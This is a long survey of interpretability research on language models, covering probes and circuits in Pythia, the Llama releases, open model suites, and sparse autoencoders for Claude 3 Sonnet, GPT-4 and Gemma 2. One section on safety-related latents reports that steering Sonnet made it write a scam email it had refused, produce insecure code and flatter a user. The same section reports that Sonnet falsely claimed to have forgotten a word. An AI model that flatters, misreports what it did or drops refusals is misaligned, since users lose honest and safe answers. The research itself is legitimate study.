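Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show an effect of frequency. The multiplication results look more gradual, since the largest model already has a gap of 47 points by that step. Small models rarely answered correctly, which limits how large their gap can be. Common numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty.

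### Sparse probes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Other researchers soon used the suite to study how models of different sizes represent features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models and limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one. If a probe can detect French from a single neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to French.

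In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the kind of superposition previously seen in toy models. Some neurons seemed to detect the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, but on a larger body of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because all three responded to it but each responded to different unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

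The middle layers contained neurons that each appeared to represent a single property, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large model probably uses more neurons to process French.

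On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but this varied by property. Parts of speech took about the same number at every size, while many facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Other properties may split across several neurons as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

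A high probe score can also be misleading. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were rare in the test data. The comparison across model sizes has a smaller weakness, because Gurnee and colleagues used the first version of Pythia, which had inconsistent training settings. EleutherAI's own results still held when it repeated its experiments on the corrected models.

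### The first sparse autoencoders on Pythia

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to test. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, avoided this by training SAEs on the residual streams of the 70-million and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. They used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and the encoder and decoder used the same directions. The dictionaries were very small by later standards. Those in the main comparison had twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions (512 in the smaller model).

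To score the latents, they used the method OpenAI had applied to GPT-2 XL's neurons. In early layers, latents scored much higher than the stream's own dimensions, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth, with ICA doing about as well by layer 4 and the SAE offering little improvement in the last layer. One possible reason is that late latents mainly affect the next token, while the score is based only on the text that activates them.

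The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 means perfect prediction. Some latents were still easy to interpret, such as one that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

Cunningham and colleagues also returned to the indirect-object task. They ran the 410-million-parameter model on two sentences with different names and copied latent values at layer 11 from one run to the other. Copying a small number of latents moved the model's predictions towards those for the other sentence. With PCA, the same shift required more directions and larger changes. But the sparsest dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, so the predictions never got as close to the target.

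### Circuits during training and across sizes

Pythia's checkpoints also let outside researchers watch circuits form during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied the indirect-object and greater-than tasks from earlier work on GPT-2 small, as well as choosing a pronoun that fits a name and making a verb agree with its subject.

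The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each connection would change the answer if it carried information from an altered sentence, because path patching every connection at every checkpoint would have been too slow. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only task performance for the two largest models.

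Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, close to the 2.5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues had seen them start to form. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the indirect-object task. The 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models improved on that task about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter one.

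The heads involved kept changing after the models had learned the tasks, but performance stayed steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head took over from the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday.

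Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method had changed along with the heads. They divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, directing attention away from it, and producing the answer. At each checkpoint they measured how much of the relevant effect passed through the expected types of head. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The same steps explained much of the behaviour of models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

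Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Heads that suppress repeated names helped Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small lowered the right name's score. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The lower correlations are weak evidence because the comparison covered at most six model sizes.

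These results are encouraging for anyone who studies small models, but they come from easy tasks. Tigges and colleagues think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer, would show less consistency. They tested the method's stability in detail only on the indirect-object task, and their measure does not rule out other mechanisms alongside the expected one.

Another concern is that each Pythia model came from a single training run. EleutherAI considered repeating the runs with different seeds, but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. PolyPythias later added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 checkpoints in total. The timing of learning was highly consistent across seeds, and so was accuracy, apart from two unstable runs. But models with the same accuracy often gave different answers. Agreement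 on individual questions settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van der Wal and colleagues compared accuracy, probes and weight statistics, but didn't test whether different runs form the same circuits.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues trained the models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, three to five times as many as were used for Pythia (*LLaMA*, 2023). They reasoned that a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one of equal quality. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its parameters, and it ran on a single GPU. The paper lists the public sources of the training text and the share from each, but Meta did not release the dataset.

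Researchers had to apply for the Llama weights and accept a noncommercial licence. Meta decided on applications case by case, according to the security news site CyberScoop. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta sent takedown requests while users adapted the models to ordinary hardware. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta complaining that its safeguards appeared minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a statement from Josh Hawley's office.

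The leak gave many more people the weights, but not the right to use them. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and licensed it for both research and commercial use, with some restrictions. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, for example, needed separate permission. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a base version and a version fine-tuned for chat. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to test the model's safety. The paper gives less detail about the training data than its predecessor did. It gives the total, 2 trillion tokens, and describes the text as "a new mix of publicly available online data".

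Llama 2 far outperforms Pythia on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Pythia's largest model scores around chance, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026). Llama 2 scored 68.9% at 70 billion parameters, close to the 70.0% scored by GPT-3.5, the closed model behind the original ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore use Llama 2 to study how a model answers exam questions correctly, while Pythia offers almost nothing to explain. Size doesn't fully account for the gain, since even the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is smaller than the largest Pythia, scored 45.3%. It was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

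The chat versions also let researchers compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning, which they could not do with EleutherAI's suite because it had only base models. Outsiders had already begun to fine-tune the first LLaMA themselves, and Prakash and colleagues examined circuits in fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model.

Researchers outside Meta cannot repeat EleutherAI's three Pythia experiments on Llama 2, because they have neither its training data nor its intermediate checkpoints. They cannot count how often a number appeared in training, test whether a passage's position in the training data affected memorisation, or repeat the end of training with different pronouns. They also cannot find out when a circuit formed. Researchers still made Llama a standard subject. Later releases included Llama Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Llama, and a 405-billion-parameter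 model that few could host.

### Fully open models after Pythia

Other developers have since released more capable models along with their data and checkpoints. The best-known series is OLMo, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Tigges and colleagues left the first OLMo out of their study because some checkpoints were missing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and describes them as competitive with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of similar size.

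*Olmo 3* (2025) extends this openness to models that reason at length before answering. Ai2 released data and checkpoints for every stage, so researchers can test whether a behaviour arose in pretraining or in later training. Outsiders can't do this with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B because Alibaba has not released its base version. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Qwen 3 32B's performance with a sixth of the training tokens. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its open models to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where reasoning abilities came from.

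Several more fully open releases followed in late 2026, with different levels of detail:

- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token: 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters. Its developers released checkpoints from every major training stage, including reinforcement learning.
- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. The data and code are open, but users must accept a usage policy before downloading the weights.
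- *SwaFlow* (2026) offers 386 saved training states and the exact order of the data. Its models turn noise into text over many steps instead of predicting one token after another. Researchers can resume training from any of the states.

### Experimental control and capability

EleutherAI used its compute for Pythia to train many small models that differ in one respect at a time, while Meta used much more to train a few Llama 2 models that work well. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 GPU-hours to train, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 368,640 and the 70-billion-parameter version took 1.7 million. Training a second Llama 2 70B on deduplicated data, as EleutherAI did for its Pythia models, would have taken about another 1.7 million GPU-hours. The compute needed for larger models is also why PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters.

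Researchers therefore have to choose a model to suit their question. To show that particular training data caused a behaviour, they need a model they can retrain, which usually means a small one. To study a behaviour that appears only in strong models, they often have to work with finished weights and can't determine how the behaviour arose. Olmo 3 eases this trade-off by providing the training history of a fairly strong model, but it comes in only two sizes, and few outsiders could afford to repeat much of its training.

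Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. It comes in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on eight GPUs, so a university group could train its own variants. Even at that size, it answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

Some of this improvement comes with less experimental control. Ai2 trained larger models on more text, from 423 billion tokens in pretraining for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so the finished models differ in more than size. Researchers can compare checkpoints trained on the same amount of text, but at 423 billion tokens the smallest model has finished pretraining and the largest is only 8% of the way through. The architecture also differs, with full attention in only a fifth of the layers. The rest are recurrent,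 meaning that they carry a running summary of earlier text. Methods for finding induction heads or name movers apply directly only to the attention layers.

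## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in small Pythia models. Anthropic published similar work on an even smaller model on 4 October. By June 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with millions of latents on commercial models. Outside researchers could read about those SAEs but couldn't download them, so they worked with smaller ones for GPT-2.

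### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and a 512-neuron MLP. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public dataset they chose over Anthropic's own to make the work easier to reproduce. A one-layer model generates very poor text, but its MLP feeds almost directly into the unembedding, so the researchers could calculate how each latent changed the score of every possible next token.

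The SAEs were trained on 8 billion MLP activation vectors. Their widths ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random seed and found a latent in its dictionary whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the closest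 match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so many latents are not just products of chance in one training run.

Dictionaries with more latents divided concepts more finely, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for that last category. Splitting also makes it unclear how many latents a dictionary should have.

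### How Anthropic judged interpretability

Bricken and colleagues had picked these examples by hand, so they also scored a random sample of latents and neurons. One of them rated each unit on a scale from 0 to 14 without knowing which kind it was. The rater proposed an explanation for the unit, then judged how well it fitted the text that activated the unit and the next tokens it promoted. The text covered the full range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if the rater sees only its strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The test was small, with 162 units and a single rater from the research team, but the gap is very large.

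The automated test is harder to trust. Claude explained and scored the latents much as GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and latents again scored higher than neurons. But the researchers also trained an SAE on the transformer after randomly shuffling its weights, and that SAE's latents had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to explain even though shuffling had destroyed what the model had learned. Human scoring favoured the real model's latents.

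Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the widest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues considered such percentages overestimates because a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similar levels.

They also expected the method to become expensive. An SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Training it might cost more than training the model.

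### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They kept the ReLU and the L1 penalty but trained on the residual stream halfway through the model instead of on an MLP layer. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the researchers expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. They also suspected that large models spread some features over the MLPs of several layers. The residual stream combines the outputs of those MLPs, so an SAE trained on it may recover a feature that no single MLP contains in full.

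| Width | Dead latents | Latents in use | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations.

Training at this size takes a lot of compute, so Templeton and colleagues first ran many smaller experiments to find how best to use a given amount. The compute required is proportional to the dictionary's width multiplied by the number of training steps. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law, with each doubling of compute reducing the loss by about the same proportion. The best width and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used these trends to choose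 the number of steps for the widest dictionary. They wanted interpretable latents, but the trends predict training loss. Dictionaries with lower loss tended to be more interpretable, though the researchers had no independent standard of quality to check this against.

Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have their own latent. The researchers looked for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked how often each name appeared in a sample of similar training text. A concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the widest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion latents in use.

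Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still contain information about the others. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. So a researcher who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

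### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent in the widest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that strongly activates it mentions the bridge, while some of the text that weakly activates it is about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

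To test whether the latent affects what Sonnet writes, the researchers fixed its value while the model ran. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back. This is equivalent to

x′ = x + (c − f(x)) d

where x is the original activation, f(x) the latent's current value, c the value that the researchers chose, and d the latent's decoder direction. With c at ten times the highest value seen in the training data, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude steered in this way for a day in May 2024.

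The other latents cancel out of the formula, so steering can work even if the dictionary reconstructs activations badly. The demonstration is good evidence that this one direction influences the model in the expected way, but much weaker evidence about the millions of other latents. Interesting effects usually required values beyond any seen in the training data, so they don't show what the latent does at its normal strength. At around 100 times the maximum seen in that data, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

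Another latent responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other errors in code, which suggests that it represents programming mistakes in general. When the researchers raised its value on correct code, Sonnet invented an error message. When they made it strongly negative on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output that the code would have produced without the mistake, and with one prompt Sonnet rewrote the code correctly.

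The most active latents on a prompt are often not the ones that most affect the answer. The researchers gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and asked how he feels. They estimated each latent's effect on the answer "sad" from gradients, then checked the estimates by setting the latents to zero one at a time. The two most influential latents represented a wish to be alone and sadness. On this prompt and one other, a latent's activity correlated at only 0.12 with the effect of setting it to zero, compared with about 0.8 for the gradient estimates.

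### Latents related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents connected with ways in which a model could cause harm. They found some for deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons, scam emails and security flaws in code, among others. Many of these changed Sonnet's behaviour as expected:

- Raising the latent for unsafe code made Sonnet write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw.
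- Raising the latent for scam emails made it write one, although it had refused the same request before.
- Raising the latent for flattery made it praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally explained that the phrase was old.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this reply. Setting the latent to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it.

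The researchers warned against reading too much into these results. A model trained on a broad range of text will represent deception because people write about it, so a latent for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. They also said they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety. To show that, a researcher would need to know when the latents are active in realistic use and whether they reliably predict harmful behaviour.

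One comparison suggests that SAE latents steer the model better than simpler methods do. For seven concepts, the researchers built a steering direction by subtracting the activations on one or two unrelated examples from those on one or two relevant ones. This direction worked about as well as the latent for two concepts and failed for the other five. However, the researchers chose these seven concepts because steering with the latent already worked, which favours the SAE. They acknowledged that simple methods might do as well or better with more examples.

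"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists many limitations. Anthropic's researchers trained the SAEs on ordinary text, without the dialogue format customers use with Claude. The L1 penalty made the SAEs underestimate how active latents were. Because the SAEs were trained on a layer in the middle of the model, they couldn't reveal features that later layers help to represent. The researchers also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in that one layer. With the methods of the time, finding all the features in every layer would have taken much more compute than training Sonnet.

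### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI described its SAE for GPT-4 in June 2024. It had 16 million latents, about half as many as Anthropic's widest, but only 7% of them were dead. That left about 15 million in use, compared with Anthropic's 12 million. Gao and colleagues credited the low share of dead latents to two changes in training. They initialized each latent's encoder and decoder to point in the same direction, and they added a second loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. Without this term, a latent that is never active gets no training signal and stays dead.

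The researchers trained the SAE on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features before the activations became narrowly focused on predicting the next token. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

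The TopK activation function keeps a fixed number of latents active, which made it easier to compare SAEs of different widths at the same sparsity. In these comparisons, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU, and its advantage grew with width. But an SAE trained to use one number of latents became much less accurate if researchers later allowed many more. Training with two different numbers at once largely solved this problem.

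Gao and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach of finding the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but doubted that it was the right goal, because people use an SAE for its latents, whereas they use a language model for its predictions. A wider SAE can also reach a lower error simply because it has more latents available. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.65. Doubling the width takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and each token takes twice as much compute to process, so the total compute roughly triples. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

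Even this SAE lost much of what GPT-4 had learned. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An account of GPT-4 based entirely on these latents would therefore describe a considerably weaker model. The estimate depends on how prediction error falls with compute for models like GPT-4, which only OpenAI knows.

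Gao and colleagues also looked for better ways to test latents, mostly on GPT-2 small. They were concerned that explanations that are too broad get high automated scores. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the latent was active, even though it also covered many in which it was inactive. This problem gets worse in wider dictionaries, where latents are more specific. When they looked at random examples instead of those that activated the latents most strongly, they found that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things.

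### What the companies released

| Work | Released | Not released |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Online viewers for 90 dictionaries; detailed training advice | Weights of the transformers and SAEs |
| Templeton and colleagues | Online viewer for selected latents; examples of steered output; description of the method | Claude 3 Sonnet's weights and size; weights of the three SAEs; units on some graphs |
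| Gao and colleagues | Code; SAEs for GPT-2 small; online viewer for these and for the GPT-4 SAE | GPT-4's weights and size; weights of the GPT-4 SAE |

To repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, an outside researcher would have needed the latent's direction, Sonnet's middle-layer activations, and a way to change those activations while the model ran. Anthropic's API provided none of these. The SAE alone would not have been enough, because it takes the model's activations as input, and only someone who can run the model's weights can get them.

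Readers can use the viewers to judge whether a label fits the passages on display, but they can't enter new text to look for cases where the latent should be active and isn't. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this themselves. Readers also can't set a latent to zero to see what changes, or repeat the search for London boroughs.

Anthropic said it kept Sonnet proprietary and withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons. Publishing an SAE would have partly revealed that size, because each decoder direction has one number for each dimension of the residual stream.

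If the companies had released the models' weights but not the SAEs, outsiders could in principle have trained their own SAEs, but most could not have afforded to. For a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, an SAE with 16 million latents has about 320 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Outsiders could test the general method on other models. Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, to do this for the one-layer study, and Nanda's results were published alongside it. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model with public weights. Many of the SAE's latents were interpretable, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret. Nanda released two SAEs, a tutorial and some rough training code so others could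 examine this problem.

### Public dictionaries for GPT-2 small

In February 2024, the independent researcher Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 latents, or 32 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions. OpenAI released SAEs for the same model in March, as part of a tool called Transformer Debugger, and again with the GPT-4 paper in June. For the first time, researchers could study latents throughout a model they already knew well without training their own SAEs.

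Bloom's training code grew into SAELens, an open-source Python library. Its other developers include David Chanin, who later audited SAEBench. A user loads a released SAE by giving its name and layer and can then run it inside a model in TransformerLens. To study the indirect-object task, for example, a researcher can list the latents active on the last token of a prompt, set one of them to zero, and measure how much the preference for the right name changes. SAELens can also train new SAEs on GPT-2 or any other model the user can run.

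Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, lets people explore latents without programming. Each latent has a page with the passages that activate it most, the next tokens it promotes and a short explanation, often written by a language model. Users can enter a sentence to see which latents activate, search for latents by description, and steer some of the models. Because anyone may run GPT-2's weights, the site can compute activations for any text a user enters. Users who doubt an explanation can therefore look for counterexamples right away.

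However, GPT-2 small was too limited to substitute for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. It can't process images, has seen little non-English text, and can't follow a program well enough to notice most mistakes. Researchers could use its SAEs to test training and scoring methods, but not to check what Anthropic had reported about latents for photographs or faulty code.

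## Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2024

By mid-2024, researchers could download SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small, but work on more capable models usually covered the residual stream at only one layer. One layer is enough to find and steer individual latents, as Anthropic did with one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but not to follow a computation through the model. On 31 July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In October, researchers at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes released a similar suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Llama Scope*.

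### What Gemma Scope covers

Gemma 2 has versions with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of the two smaller models. The first is the combined output of the attention heads, before the linear map that converts it to the residual stream's size. The second is the output of the MLP, and the third is the residual stream after the MLP has added its output.

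| Model | Layers | Width at all three sites in every layer | Width in the residual stream at selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 26 | 16K and 66K | 33K, 131K, 262K and 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B base | 42 | 16K and 131K | 33K, 66K, 262K and 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B base | 46 | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B instruct | 42 | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

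The sets that cover every layer contain 408 SAEs: 26 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths for the 2B model, and 42 × 3 × 2 for the 9B. Together they have about 25 million latents, and the six SAEs with a million latents each bring the total above 30 million. Many of these latents probably overlap, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

DeepMind released more than 2,000 SAEs, with several levels of sparsity for each combination of model, site, layer and width. For example, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* repository has five SAEs with 16K latents for layer 9 of the instruct model, which average 14, 26, 47, 88 and 186 active latents per token. Researchers can use the sparsest SAE to get a short list of latents to read, or the densest to get a more accurate reconstruction.

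The suite also includes a transcoder for each MLP in the 2B model. At the same sparsity, these transcoders raised prediction error more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did, although an earlier study of GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including Gemma's different MLP design and a mistake in one of the two implementations.

### From text to a finished dictionary

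To make the SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues first ran Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution that Google had used to pretrain the original Gemma models. They recorded the activations at each site, leaving out padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. They stored the activations on hard drives as 32-bit numbers.

Activations from the same document tend to resemble one another, so training an SAE on them in their original order would give it long runs of similar examples. The researchers therefore shuffled the activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that shuffling the whole dataset would not help much more, but did not test this.

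The researchers next put all sites on the same scale by dividing the activations at each site by a constant C, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. The typical length of an activation vector varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, while training balances squared reconstruction error against a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. If activations at one layer are ten times as long as at another, their squared errors are about a hundred times as large, and the same λ has almost no effect. After the rescaling, the same training settings worked throughout the model.

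Users don't have to repeat this step. During training, the SAE computed

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

where x is the original activation and θ holds the latents' thresholds. After training, the researchers replaced the constants with

b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec, b′_dec = C b_dec, θ′ = Cθ

and left both weight matrices unchanged. Every value that enters JumpReLU is now C times as large, and so is every threshold, so exactly the same latents are active. With C = 50, for instance, a latent with a raw value of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1 now has a raw value of 10 and a threshold of 5. The published SAE takes activations straight from the model and returns reconstructions at the model's own scale.

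Each SAE started with random decoder directions of length 1 and an encoder that was the decoder's transpose, so each latent initially detected the same direction it wrote. Each training step used 4,096 activations. The penalty rose from zero to λ over the first 10,000 steps. The researchers reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each step. The narrowest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and nearly all the others on 8 billion.

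The researchers varied λ between training runs to produce different levels of sparsity. Because the runs used the same activations, servers read the data from disk once and passed it to several runs. If a run fell behind, the servers reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

### What the suite cost

The table shows the resources needed for one SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of the 9B model, where each activation has 3,584 numbers.

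| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | 8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes | 115 TB |
| Weights in the SAE | 2 matrices × 3,584 × 131,072 | 0.94 billion |
| Size of the finished SAE | 0.94 billion × 4 bytes | 3.8 GB |
| Training steps | 8 billion ÷ 4,096 | 1.95 million |
| Training time on eight TPUv3 chips | 1.95 million × 45 milliseconds | about 24 hours |
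| Data read during training | 4,096 × 3,584 × 4 bytes every 45 milliseconds | 1.3 GB per second |

Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per step on Google's TPUv3 processors. Many university groups could get a day on eight such chips. The activations are harder to manage, since they would fill six 20 TB hard drives and the training program has to read them several times faster than one drive allows.

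A full suite takes far more compute and storage. The 9B model has 126 sites (42 layers × 3), so training one SAE of this width for each would take the same eight chips about four months. Training them at five levels of sparsity would take about 21 months, not counting the narrower SAEs, the other models or the work of generating the activations. Storing activations from 8 billion tokens for every site in both smaller models takes about 17 PiB, and DeepMind saved about 20 PiB in total, enough to fill more than a thousand 20 TB drives. The project used over a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues estimated that this was about 15% of the compute Google used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the larger model whose outputs Gemma learned from.

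Storing the activations avoided rerunning the model for every SAE, which would have taken much more computation than the training itself. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while training an SAE takes about six per weight. For the 9B model, that is about 18 billion operations per token to compute the activations at every layer and 5.6 billion to train one SAE with 131,072 latents. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. With the activations stored, they could also retrain an SAE whenever they wanted to change a setting.

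A university group that downloads one of these SAEs needs a GPU that can run Gemma 2 and 3.8 GB of disk space instead of 115 TB. It can also compare dozens of layers, which it could hardly have afforded to do if it had to train its own SAEs. It cannot retrain the SAEs on exactly the same text, because Google has not published the Gemma training data.

### Sparsity, width and kinds of text

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the SAEs mainly by plotting delta loss, the rise in the model's prediction error with the SAE inserted, against the number of active latents. Delta loss fell as the number of active latents rose, and the curves changed smoothly from layer to layer in both models. A failed training run would have stood out in these plots, so their consistency gives researchers more confidence when comparing layers.

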